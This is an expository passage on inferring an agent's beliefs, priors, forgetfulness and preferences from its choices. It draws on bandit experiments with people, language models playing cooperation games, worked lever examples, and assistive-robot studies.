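Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about what outcomes the agent expects from its actions. For softmax agents, a wrong noise level doesn't cause this problem, because it only rescales the inferred reward and leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

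These guarantees concern the worst case, while Chan and colleagues mostly report averages over simple rewards. Few real preferences resemble the room with a reward of 900 followed by a penalty of 1,000. In the earlier lever example, mistaking a discount factor of 0.9 for 0.8 meant inferring p = 0.46 instead of 0.3, a serious but limited error. Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the set of possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still includes the true reward.

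### An agent that forgets

Forgetting hides one of the clearest signs of a mistaken belief, which is a lasting switch to the mystery arm after an accidental pull. If the agent forgets the champagne it found, it goes back to chocolate, just like an agent that has always known the arm is empty.

Suppose an agent with p = 0.001 has just found champagne by accident. It has a 5% slip rate and a probability θ of losing the memory before its next choice. With θ = 0, it returns to chocolate only by slipping, so the probability of returning is 0.05. With θ = 0.4, the probability is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. With θ = 1, it is 0.95, the same as for the agent that knows the lever is empty.

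*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) infers a single limit on memory and tracks the beliefs that result, whereas Shah and colleagues tried to learn a whole planner. The simulated agent in a T-shaped maze has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, remember it, and go to the end of the T with the same object. At every step, each memory of the object has a probability θ of disappearing. The agent works out its belief from the memories that remain, so its belief can change even when it sees nothing new. Apart from some noise, it then acts as well as it can on that belief.

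Agents with different values of θ learned recognisably different habits. With perfect memory, the agent looked once and went straight to the correct end. At θ = 0.4, the agent has only a 0.6³ ≈ 22% chance of remembering a single sighting for three steps, and it learned to look several times before leaving. At θ = 0.7, it sometimes went back to check. With no memory, it guessed without looking.

The observer sees what the agent sees and does, but doesn't know θ or what the agent remembers. Considering every possible sequence of memories would soon become impractical, so Zhu and colleagues use nested particle filtering. The observer keeps a set of candidate values of θ, and for each value a sample of memories that the agent might have. After every action, the observer updates them:

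1. Add the latest observation to each sampled memory, then let parts of it disappear at the rate θ.
2. Work out what an agent with that memory would believe.
3. Find how likely an agent with that belief and that θ would be to take the action just seen.
4. Give more weight to the memories that made the action likely, and to the values of θ whose memories did so on average.

In the lever example, if θ = 0 and θ = 0.4 are equally likely at first, one return to chocolate multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 0.41 / 0.05, or about 8, and so raises its probability from 50% to 89%. If θ is 0.4, there is then a 93% chance (0.38 / 0.41) that the agent has forgotten the champagne. The observer thus estimates the agent's forgetfulness and its current belief together.

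Zhu and colleagues tested the method on agents with θ = 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, with five runs for each. After 100 steps, the average error in θ was 0.0087. It had fallen by 90% by step 45 and by 95% by step 78. Some values were hard to tell apart at first. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the observer's estimate wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 because the two values produced similar actions.

They also trained an assistant that used these estimates. It could remind the agent of what the agent had seen, for a small penalty, or suggest a move, for a larger one. It rarely interrupted agents with θ of 0.3 or less, gave many more reminders and suggestions when θ was between 0.4 and 0.8, and mostly suggested moves when θ was 0.9 or more, where the agent would forget a reminder almost at once.

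The small error is impressive, but the observer was given the maze, the goal and the exact way in which memories disappear, and the true θ was always one of its eleven candidates. Zhu and colleagues also report errors only for θ, not for the inferred beliefs. They acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for sophisticated agents. People, for instance, may remember a terrible meal for much longer than a pleasant one.

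### Separating preferences from errors in language models

Language models allow a different kind of test, because researchers can tell a model what to value and then see whether its choices reflect that. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) runs this test on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three kinds of game against a scripted partner for one to five rounds. In the first, the players contributed to a common fund; in the second, they had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss; and in the third, they drew on a resource that could run out.

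The observer estimates how much weight the model gives to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. At the same time, the observer estimates five features of its decision-making: how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, how closely it follows the values of its options, how much it tends to repeat itself, and how often it picks at random. The probability of an action is

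$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)P_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega P_{\text{one}}(a)\big]+\frac{\epsilon}{|A|}$$

Here ε is the probability that the agent picks at random among the |A| available actions, and ω is the probability that it looks only one step ahead. P_full and P_one are softmax choice probabilities, adjusted for repetition. P_full is for a planner that considers all the remaining rounds, and P_one is for a greedy planner.

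An agent's preferences can be confused with its planning. Suppose each token put into the common fund returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the giver's last contribution. A selfish planner gives, because losing 0.6 now brings back 0.8 in the next round. A greedy player, who considers only the current round, also gives if it cares equally about both players, because the partner gains more than the giver loses. In the last round, the selfish planner stops giving and the caring player continues. A player that never gives is probably both selfish and greedy.

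Abels and colleagues wrote 24 sets of instructions, each describing different priorities, and added a control condition without them. They generated 500 scenarios for each game. Under each condition, every model played 100 of these scenarios ten times and the other 400 once. The repeated plays help separate random choices from stable ones. The starting probabilities favoured good planning, which is a version of the near-optimal assumption that Shah and colleagues tested.

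The inferred priorities followed the instructions fairly closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 depending on the game, but there were some large gaps. When the models were told to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on it was 0.985 in the game about avoiding a loss but 0.423 in the game about a shared resource. Allowing both priorities and planning to vary predicted new choices better than assuming that the models planned optimally for the priorities in their instructions. It also predicted them better than fixing the priorities and estimating only the errors, so poor planning alone doesn't explain the gaps.

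The control condition gave similar evidence. All three models weighted their own and their partner's earnings about equally in separate one-off choices, but gave almost no weight to their partner's earnings in the games. Bad planning is unlikely to explain this difference, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted.

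Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in another. In most comparisons, they predicted at least as many choices correctly as the assumption that a model optimally pursued its instructions. This suggests that the estimates captured something stable about the models, but they may not have separated preferences from errors correctly. Abels and colleagues say that estimating the two together does not establish a unique way to separate them.

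The study also leaves out the kind of uncertainty the mystery arm involves. Every prompt included the partner's rule, so the observer could calculate what each model should expect. If a model had to guess how its partner would respond, it might keep its tokens because it wrongly expected nothing in return, and an observer who overlooked the mistake could conclude that it was selfish.

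## How well do these inferences work on people?

Abels and colleagues could compare the priorities they inferred for a language model with the instructions they had given it. Researchers cannot set a person's prior by instruction, so they have checked their inferences about people against the true odds in a game, people's stated expectations, the way choices change when more turns remain, and eye movements.

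### Optimists and pessimists want different arms

*A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems* (Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers, 2008) studied 451 people at the University of Amsterdam who each played 20 games. Each game had four arms and 15 pulls, and each arm's payout rate came from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, with a mean of 0.5. The observer's model assumed that each player had their own Beta prior, planned optimally from it, and occasionally made mistakes. The observer then looked for the prior that best explained the player's pulls.

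This can work because players with different priors want different arms in the same position. In one of the paper's examples, a player has two pulls left. The player has never tried arm A, and has had one win and one loss on B, two wins and three losses on C, and a single loss on D. The estimated payout rates under three priors are:

| Player's prior | A (untried) | B (1 win, 1 loss) | C (2 wins, 3 losses) | D (1 loss) |
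|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1), optimistic | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Beta(1, 2), doubtful | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Beta(1, 6), pessimistic | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

With these numbers, the arm with the highest estimate is also the best one to pull. The optimist pulls the new arm, the doubtful player pulls B, and the pessimist pulls the arm that has won most often. No prior makes D the best choice.

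Steyvers and colleagues also fitted three simpler rules: picking at random, win-stay-lose-shift, and picking the arm with the best record so far. When they simulated players who followed each rule exactly, the calculation identified the right rule at least 98% of the time.

Win-stay-lose-shift was the best fit for about half of the real players. The rest were split fairly evenly between the best-record rule and the optimal planner, except for a handful who seemed to guess. Someone who reacts only to the last result isn't using a prior, so any prior an observer fits to their pulls describes a habit rather than what they believed. Among the players who resembled optimal planners, the inferred expectations varied widely, and most players held them less firmly than the true distribution justified.

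Steyvers and colleagues also gave the players a battery of psychological tests. The priors that the model inferred for players with higher general intelligence were slightly closer to the truth (intelligence had a correlation of −0.18 with the size of the error). Average winnings showed no clear relationship with intelligence, which suggests that the inferred priors contain information that average winnings don't. The correlations are small, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

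### Players who expect the arms to change

Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, refitted the same 451 players with a different assumption about learning. In their "dynamic belief model", the player thinks that an arm keeps its payout rate from one turn to the next with probability γ, and otherwise gets a new rate drawn from the prior. (This γ has nothing to do with discounting.) The player's estimate for an arm therefore slides towards the prior average θ₀ on every turn:

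$$\hat\theta_{\text{next}}=\gamma\,\hat\theta+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_0$$

The best fit had γ = 0.81, so the players acted as though an arm changed about every five turns, although no arm ever changed during a game. The inferred prior was Beta(0.65, 1.05), which has a mean of 0.38 instead of the true 0.5. If a player with these beliefs concludes that an arm's reward rate is 0.9 and then ignores the arm for five turns, they expect a rate of only 0.56.

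Zhang and Yu combined this with a planning shortcut called the knowledge gradient. The player assumes they will learn nothing after the next pull, and scores each arm by adding its estimated reward rate to the expected gain on later turns from what that pull reveals. Suppose a known arm has a reward rate of 0.6 and an untried arm has a Beta(1, 1) prior. One pull of the untried arm will move its estimate to 0.67 or 0.33, so the best available estimate afterwards will be 0.67 or 0.6. The average is 0.633, a gain of 0.033 on each later turn. The untried arm therefore scores 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 with ten turns to follow, which is above the known arm's 0.6, but only 0.57 with two.

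When Zhang and Yu applied the calculation to simulated players who planned perfectly and knew the true distribution, it returned Beta(1.93, 2.15), which is almost exactly right, so the calculation doesn't produce pessimism by itself. But real players may depart from the model in ways that simulated players don't, and the figure of 0.38 comes from a fit that gave all 451 people the same prior. The inferred belief would be wrong given the true odds, but that doesn't show that anyone held it.

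### Asking about the arms nobody pulled

In *Why so gloomy?* (2018), Guo and Angela Yu compared the inferred priors with what people said they expected. At the end of a game, a player's estimate of the payout rate of an arm they never tried should match the expectation they started with.

The task was presented to 107 students as ice fishing. Each game had four fishing holes and 15 attempts, and each hole's chance of a catch stayed the same throughout the game. The students played 50 games on each of four lakes. Holes gave a fish 67% of the time on average on the two rich lakes and 33% on the two poor ones. In both the rich pair and the poor pair, the holes differed a lot on one lake and only a little on the other. Before starting on a lake, the students learned whether fish were abundant there and saw the catch from ten attempts at each of 20 random spots. At the end of every game, 32 of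 the students estimated the chance of a catch at each hole they had never tried.

The students' estimates were significantly below the true average on every lake except the poor one where the holes were similar. The estimates also varied little, with no statistically significant differences between the four lakes, even though the students had seen how the fishing was. The paper shows the average estimates only in a graph, but for scale, someone who answered 0.33 for every lake would be right about the poor lakes and give half the true average for the rich ones. Bad luck can't explain the low estimates, because the students caught more fish than they would have by choosing holes at random.

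Guo and Yu then inferred the priors from the choices of all 107 students, under three assumptions about how people learn. The simplest is a reinforcement-learning rule, in which the player moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. The other two are Bayesian, and differ in whether the player thinks the holes can change.

| Assumption about the player | Typical probability given to the hole the player chose | Inferred starting expectations |
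|---|---|---|
| Thinks that holes may change | 0.418 | About the same on every lake |
| Follows the reinforcement-learning rule | 0.404 | Differ between lakes |
| Knows that holes stay the same | 0.386 | Differ between lakes, closely following the true averages |

Guessing would give 0.25. An observer who assumed the students knew the holes were fixed would conclude that they had taken in the difference between rich and poor lakes, while one who assumed they expected changes would conclude that they had ignored it. The two observers saw the same choices and predicted the next one almost equally well. The students' own estimates agree better with the second observer.

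The two assumptions differ most clearly after a surprise. Suppose a player on the varied poor lake starts with the correct prior, Beta(2, 4), and gets three fish from a hole and then nothing. A player who thinks the hole's rate is fixed estimates it at 0.50. One who thinks rates change about every four turns, as the fit for the poor lakes implies, estimates it at 0.39, because the miss may mean the rate has dropped. In the paper's version of softmax choice, the probability of choosing a hole is proportional to its estimated rate raised to a power. With a power of 6 and the other three holes untried, the first player stays 79% of the time and the second 46%. The real students switched about as readily as the dynamic belief model predicted, and more readily than the other two models predicted.

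### How far do the two measures agree?

The agreement is encouraging, but it is only between averages. One of Guo and Yu's reviewers asked whether students who gave lower estimates also chose differently, and the paper doesn't report such a comparison. An observer needs that link to infer what a particular person expects from their choices. Another reviewer wished the students had said how confident they were, which would have helped distinguish firm beliefs from vague guesses.

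The evidence that the students ignored the lakes is also weaker than it may sound. Only 32 people gave estimates, and the comparison between rich and poor lakes was fairly close to significance (p = 0.09), so there may well have been a modest difference that the study was too small to detect.

The estimates themselves could be misleading. Guo and Yu consider that people may understate the value of options they rejected, or may have avoided those holes because they already expected less from them. They reply that neither explanation accounts for the larger shortfall on the rich lakes. However, people would produce the same pattern if they habitually gave a similar low answer after every game, and they were paid for the fish they caught, not for accurate estimates. The main reason to take the pessimism seriously is that two such different measures both suggest it.

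It is less clear how the students planned. Zhang and Yu found that the knowledge gradient explained people's choices best, but they did not try softmax choice. When Guo and Yu compared softmax with a noisy version of the knowledge gradient, softmax fitted 44 students better, the knowledge gradient fitted another 44 better, and the two fitted 19 equally well.

If people expect too little, they may not lose much reward by it. Guo and Yu (2019), in *Human learning and decision-making in the bandit task*, simulated players with different starting expectations. A player who correctly assumed that the holes were fixed and chose by the knowledge gradient earned most with an accurate prior. But a player who expected changes and chose by softmax often left good holes too soon. Low expectations of the other holes made this player stay longer, and with the most profitable prior it switched after a surprise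 loss almost exactly as often as a perfect planner. The students were pessimistic, but less so than the most profitable prior. An observer who takes low expectations as a sign of poor play would therefore be wrong.

### Separating curiosity from chance

When people choose freely, it's hard to tell whether they pulled an arm to learn about it. They more often pull the arm that looks better, so the arm they know less about is usually also the one that looks worse. A pull of that arm might be a deliberate test or a mistake.

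The Horizon Task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoids this problem by controlling the first four pulls. Each of the two arms gives between 1 and 100 points, varying around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 8. The player has to pull each arm twice, or one arm once and the other three times. Then the player gets either one free choice or six, and knows which from the start. The researchers analyse only the first free choice, which the player makes before their own preferences have affected what they know about the arms.

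A player with only one choice left can't use anything they learn, so the short games provide a baseline. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that this baseline accounts for a player's general liking or dislike of the unknown. The relevant measure is how players' choices change when they have six turns instead of one.

After unequal forced pulls, the probability of choosing the less familiar arm is

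$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta R+A)/\sigma}}$$

apart from a small allowance for favouring the left or the right. Here ΔR is how many points better the less familiar arm has looked so far, A is an information bonus in points, and σ is the amount of noise. The table gives the probability for three imaginary players:

| Player | Looks 8 points worse | Looks equal | Looks 8 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
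| No bonus, σ = 8 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| No bonus, σ = 16 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Bonus of 8, σ = 8 | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Extra noise brings every choice closer to chance, but a player with no bonus still picks each arm half the time when the arms look equal. A bonus makes the player favour the less familiar arm even when the arms look equal. The researchers can therefore estimate noise and the bonus separately, and the games with equal forced pulls give another measure of noise.

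The information bonus and the noise both increased in the longer games. With six choices to come, players picked the less familiar arm half the time even when it had looked 8 points worse. The bonus was larger in the long games for 25 of 30 players (t = 5.05, an average increase of about 0.9 standard deviations), and the noise was greater for 28 of the 30. A perfect planner's bonus would also be larger in the long games, but smaller than people's, and its choices would have no noise.

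The larger bonus is good evidence that people know they are unsure of the arms' averages, because an agent sure of both would choose the same way in long and short games.

The earlier calculations gave the agent the same slip rate however many turns it had left, but people seem to choose more randomly when they have more time to benefit from what they find. An observer who treats this extra randomness as carelessness may underrate how well someone is playing, since *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* reports that random exploration can come close to optimal performance.

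### From groups to individuals

Later studies have found the same averages. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that information seeking and noise both rise with the number of choices. Researchers have since used the task to compare groups. For example, *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* examines why older adults explore less randomly.

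To draw conclusions about one person, an observer needs a measure that gives similar results when that person plays again. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz tested this with the Horizon Task and two other bandit tasks in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025). They had usable data from 236 people in a first session and from 175 of them six weeks later.

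As a group, people sought more information in the longer games in both sessions, but they chose more randomly in those games only in the first session. Individuals' scores were less consistent between sessions. On a scale where 1 means that people's relative scores stayed the same and 0 means that first-session scores don't predict second-session scores, information seeking in the Horizon Task scored 0.30 and random choice about 0.11. The corresponding measures in the other two tasks scored around 0.5. How often a person switched arms, which can be measured without a model, was more repeatable than any of these, at 0.56 to 0.69.

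Witte and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the Horizon Task's use of differences. If the scores from short and long games are each repeatable to degree r and have a correlation of ρ with each other, and both vary equally between people, the repeatability of the difference is

$$r_{\text{diff}}=\frac{r-\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With r = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, this comes to 0.25. Subtracting one score from the other makes the task informative about people in general, but it also makes the task less informative about any one person, because it removes much of what is stable about that person and leaves most of the measurement error.

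People who sought information in one task didn't reliably do so in another. The Horizon Task's measure of information seeking correlated at only 0.12 and 0.17 with the measures from the other two tasks, which correlated at 0.39 with each other. In a task where the rewards of all four arms kept changing, people on average avoided the arms they were unsure about. An observer who saw someone do only that task might have concluded that the person had no interest in learning.

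Witte and colleagues did better when they simplified the models and combined all three tasks. They could then identify a general tendency to follow estimated values and another to seek information. But both were strongly correlated with working memory, so someone who seems incurious may just have trouble keeping track of the results. Neither tendency was significantly related to how exploratory people said they were.

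### Hope or curiosity?

Someone who tries an unfamiliar arm may expect it to pay well or may just want to find out what it pays. Guo and Yu (2021) faced this problem in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, with data from a three-armed task similar to the Horizon Task. In half of the games, 21 people saw four payouts from one arm, two from another, and none from the third. Nineteen of them then picked the unseen arm on about 68% of their first free choices.

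In the best-fitting model, this is the result of curiosity. The model includes a bonus for uncertainty, and the player's estimate for an unchosen arm moves 6% of the way towards −82 on each turn, although the arms gave between 1 and 100 points. At the average settings, the estimate for an unseen arm falls from 40 points to about 2 after the six forced pulls. But the player's uncertainty about that arm has a standard deviation of about 18 points, and the model adds 4.05 points for each of these, or about 73 points, which brings the arm's total to about 75.

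A player who still expected 40 points and had a bonus of 35 would also rate the arm at 75. These two players would make the same first free choice, just as the keen agent and the hopeful agent did when each had one turn. Their later choices can tell them apart, because the uncertainty and its bonus shrink sharply once a player has tried the new arm. A curious player then has much less reason to stay, while a hopeful player's decision depends mainly on whether the arm paid well. In the experiment, people tended to move away from a new arm after trying it once.

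Guo and Yu inferred a much smaller bonus when they used a model in which players correctly assumed that the arms were fixed, or a standard reinforcement-learning model. So the observer's assumption about how people learn affects how curious those people seem, much as it affected how well the fishing students seemed to know their lakes.

Guo and Yu tested their procedure on simulated players with known settings, and the recovered settings correlated with the true ones at 0.85 to 0.92. Even so, the −82 is better understood as a measure of how quickly people lose interest in an option they have been neglecting. Probably no one expected to lose 82 points, since no arm could pay less than 1.

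### Watching the eyes

In a two-armed bandit experiment, a player's choice shows which arm they prefer, but not by how much. For *Nonparametric Learning Rules from Bandit Experiments*, Kayaba, Yingyao Hu and Matthew Shum used eye movements as well as choices and rewards. The less sure a player is, the more they may look back and forth between the arms. This extra signal let the researchers estimate how beliefs changed after each result without first assuming that players follow Bayes' rule or any other learning rule.

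In one study, people were more reluctant to lower their opinion of an arm after a failure than to raise it after a success. An observer who assumed they followed Bayes' rule would have missed this asymmetry and might have attributed their persistence after losses to a strong prior.

Eye movements still need interpreting. People may look at an arm because it just paid out or because they are about to press its button, regardless of how much reward they expect from it. Eye movements are most useful if they provide information about people's beliefs that their choices don't, and the observer has to assume that they do.

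### People as observers

The models can also be tested against people's judgements of one another. In work on inverse planning, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people short animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. The student can see one truck from the start, but a building hides a second parking spot. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. A natural explanation is that the student was hoping to find the Mexican truck, which wasn't there.

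Viewers rated how much the student liked each kind of food and what the student had expected to find behind the building. The model's answers correlated at 0.90 with the ratings of desires and 0.76 with the ratings of beliefs. A route gives fairly direct evidence about tastes because it ends at the truck the student chose. It reveals what the student expected only through a detour that would otherwise make no sense.

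As with the noodle-shop stories of Evans and colleagues, a good score shows only that the model reasons like the viewers. In everyday life, observers seldom find out what the people they watch believed, so they may get little practice at noticing their mistakes.

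## What can an observer learn by changing the situation?

An observer who can change the task can cause revealing events, such as a slip or a surprise, instead of waiting for them. In the running example, the agent has ten turns and keeps taking the chocolate, which is worth 10. It may know that the lever is empty, or be sure of this and wrong. It may be unsure, with p = 0.05, or it may be greedy, with p = 0.3 but considering only the next pull. Or it may value champagne at only 5.

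### Changing the turns, the chocolate or the lever

Suppose the observer announces that there will be twenty turns instead of ten. The trial threshold falls from 1/11 to 1/21, just below 0.05, so the unsure agent now tries the lever. The others still refuse, because the greedy agent ignores the extra turns and a nearly certain agent would need far more of them. The observer can therefore use a longer horizon to identify agents that have some doubt and plan ahead.

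Lowering the value of the chocolate leads more of the agents to try the lever. When the chocolate is worth 5.5, the unsure agent and the greedy agent both try it, but the agent that values champagne at 5 does not, whatever it thinks the lever holds. An agent with p = 0.001 tries the lever only when the chocolate is worth less than 0.2, and one with p = 0 takes the chocolate as long as it is worth anything. If the observer knows the agent's tastes and how it plans, they can measure its confidence by lowering the chocolate's value step by step, but they can't tell from this whether that confidence is justified.

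An observer can also use the two changes together to tell an unsure agent from a greedy one. Increasing the number of turns from ten to twenty raises the unsure agent's break-even value from 6.9 to 10.3 but leaves the greedy agent's at 6.

The observer can test whether a confident agent is right by locking away the chocolate for one turn. The agent then makes the informative pull that it would otherwise make only by mistake, and the observer can interpret its next choices as it would after such a mistake. If the observer also sees what comes out, it can judge the belief without those choices. This matters when the agent's p is exactly zero, because that agent might go back to chocolate even after drinking the champagne.

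A forced trial destroys the evidence of how unsure the agent was. Once they have found champagne, the agents that had p = 0.001, 0.05 and 0.3 all stay with it. An observer who wants to measure that doubt should do so before forcing the trial.

Fitting the lever with a glass front has the same effect as a forced trial, without making the agent give up a chocolate. The observer can also tell knowledge from a lucky guess by refilling the lever without announcing it. An agent that peeks inside every morning will start pulling the lever, while one that was right by luck will now wrongly keep refusing.

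### What an agent would pay to be told

The observer can also offer to sell the agent the truth about the lever. An agent that would otherwise refuse gets Tc from chocolate. If it learns the contents first, it gets TH with probability p and Tc otherwise, so the information is worth

$$pT(H-c)$$

With p = 0.05, ten turns and the usual payoffs, this is 5, or half a chocolate. The agent would give up that much to be told about a lever that it will not try. A trial offers the same expected gain of 5, but the agent loses a whole chocolate if the lever is empty. It thinks this is 95% likely, so the expected loss is 9.5.

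An agent that would try the lever anyway gains something else from being told, because it avoids wasting a turn on an empty lever. For this agent the information is worth (1 − p)c. The most that an agent would pay, with ten turns, is therefore highest when it can hardly decide:

| Agent's p | Choice without information | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | refuses | 0 |
| 0.001 | refuses | 0.1 |
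| 0.05 | refuses | 5 |
| 1/11 | indifferent | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | tries | 5 |
| 0.99 | tries | 0.1 |
| 1 | pulls throughout | 0 |

A price of 5 fits both p = 0.05 and p = 0.5, but the agent's choice of lever shows which it is.

An agent that knows the lever is empty pays nothing for information about it, and so does an agent that is completely certain the lever is empty but is wrong. Neither expects the answer to change its choice, and *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) explains that information has no instrumental value unless it can affect a choice. Of these five changes, only disclosure or a forced trial can distinguish the two agents.

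For the same reason, the observer should sell the full answer rather than a hint. A tip that is right 60% of the time could raise the unsure agent's p only from 0.05 to 0.07. That is still below 1/11, so the agent would refuse regardless of the tip, which makes the tip worthless to it. A tip that is right 70% of the time is worth 0.65.

If the observer doesn't know how much the agent likes champagne, one price isn't enough to determine p. An agent with p = 0.05 and H = 20 would pay 5, and so would an agent with p = 0.25 and H = 12. Raising the value of chocolate from 10 to 11 lowers their prices to 4.5 and 2.5. Each unit added to the chocolate's value lowers the price by pT, so the observer can divide that fall by the number of turns, T, to get p, and then calculate H from either price.

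Greed can also distort the price an agent will pay. The greedy agent with p = 0.3 considers only the next pull and pays 3, the same as a good planner with p = 0.03. An observer can tell them apart by doubling the number of turns, which doubles the planner's price but doesn't change the greedy agent's. Varying the number of turns also helps to detect curiosity, much as the Horizon Task does, because someone who likes knowing for its own sake will pay something even when there is little time left to use the answer.

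Real prices are harder to interpret than these. Hoffman (2011), in *demand for information*, had internet businesspeople guess the prices of domain names and the quality of websites, then let them buy information to improve their guesses. They paid too little, both for information of known accuracy and for the opinions of other experts. A low price still reflects what people believe if they underpay because they are overconfident, but if they just dislike paying for information, an observer who infers p from the price will overestimate how certain they are.

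### When the agent doubts the observer

Telling works only if the agent believes what it hears. Suppose the observer says that the lever holds champagne. The agent expects to hear this if it is true, but thinks there is also a probability f of hearing it when the lever is empty. It tries the lever only if

$$f<\frac{pT(H-c)}{(1-p)c}$$

With ten turns, an agent with p = 0.05 will try the lever if it puts f below 53%, while an agent with p = 0.001 will do so only if it puts f below 1%. A refusal after the announcement therefore doesn't show by itself whether the cause is a firm belief about the lever or a low opinion of the observer.

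The agent will also pay less for information it distrusts. If the unsure agent thinks that an empty lever would be described as full one time in five, it will pay 3.1 instead of 5, and an observer who assumes the agent trusts the information will infer p = 0.03. The observer can measure trust separately by making claims about other levers that the agent can check, or avoid the problem by showing the agent what the lever contains.

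The table shows how each agent responds to the five changes, starting from ten turns and chocolate worth 10. "Stays" means the agent keeps pulling the mystery arm.

| Change | Knows that the lever is empty | Certain that it is empty, but wrong | Unsure (p = 0.05) | Greedy (p = 0.3) | Values champagne at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty turns | Refuses | Refuses | Tries | Refuses | Refuses |
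| Chocolate worth 5.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Tries | Tries | Refuses |
| One forced trial | Goes back to chocolate | Stays, if anything can change its mind | Stays if it finds champagne | Stays if it finds champagne | Goes back to chocolate |
| Contents revealed, and believed | Refuses | Switches to champagne | Switches if there is champagne | Switches if there is champagne | Refuses |
| Information for sale | Pays 0 | Pays 0 | Pays up to 5 | Pays up to 3 | Pays 0 |

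### A helper that picks the arms

A robot designed to help someone has a practical reason to force trials. In the main part of Chan and colleagues' work on the assistive bandit, a person asks for an arm in each round, a robot decides which arm to pull, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees only the requests, so it has to infer from them what the person has learned.

If the person already knows the best arm and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can pull whichever arm the person has asked for most often. The total expected loss is then finite, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning. The proof uses a greedy person with one known arm and one unknown arm, as in the running example. After some bad luck, the person asks for the known arm, the robot pulls it, and neither has any reason to change. With positive probability, they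 stay on the worse arm forever.

A robot that sometimes overrules the person can prevent this. It tries every arm from time to time, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise pulls the arm the person has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss per round then shrinks to zero if the person asks most often for the arm with the best average so far.

They also trained robots to assist five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds with four arms. The table gives the change in total reward compared with leaving the person alone:

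| Person's strategy | Robot knows the strategy | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Robot assumes an informed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The Gittins player was already close to the best possible, and the imperfectly trained robot made it do worse. The other four players did better with a robot trained for their strategy. The robot trained to help an ε-greedy person also helped all four, which is encouraging because nobody knows exactly how a real person learns. But robots trained on other wrong guesses about a player's strategy often made the player do worse.

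Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from the robot's help because its choices are the easiest to interpret. Its average loss fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player.

In another version, the robot must either pull an arm itself or let the person choose, so it gives up its own pull each time it watches. The robots learned to try all the arms on the person's behalf, then let the person choose, then pull the chosen arm for the remaining rounds. Robots trained on the assumption that the person was informed skipped the initial trials.

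The opening stage gives the person the knowledge that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes they already have, so their next choices are good evidence of what they like. This is a sensible way to help, but the observer learns little about what the person believed beforehand.

Later work changes what the person and the assistant each know. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) let the robot see the rewards so that it can correct for a person's aversion to risk. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person knows their preference in every round, and the assistant sees the reward but not the preference behind it.

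*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) points out that when a helper chooses its own behaviour, it in effect designs the tasks in which the person acts. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends reward inference to demonstrations from several designed environments.

Varying the options matters even when the person learns well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if all the observer knows is that a learner's average regret shrinks to zero, the learner's behaviour generally reveals only its preferred action in each situation. The observer could find the second choice by removing the preferred action.

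### Putting many goals to an artificial agent

Researchers can restart an artificial agent from the same state, give it a different goal and see what it does, as often as they like, which they can't do with a person. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this to recover what an agent must have learned about its surroundings. Its method infers a model of the environment from the agent's behaviour and goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from behaviour and a model of the environment.

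The unknown is a transition probability, the chance that a particular action in a particular situation leads to a particular result. Suppose a lever gives champagne on 35% of pulls, and the researchers tell the agent to pull it 20 times. The agent succeeds if it presses the left button first and then gets champagne at most r times, or if it presses the right button first and then gets champagne more than r times. Its choice of button therefore indicates which result it considers more likely.

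They repeat this for every r from 0 upwards. When r is 6, more than six successes is the better bet, with a 58% chance. When r is 7, seven or fewer is the better bet, with a 60% chance. An agent that bets well therefore switches buttons when r goes from 6 to 7, and it would switch there only if the success rate were between about 0.33 and 0.38. More pulls would narrow this range.

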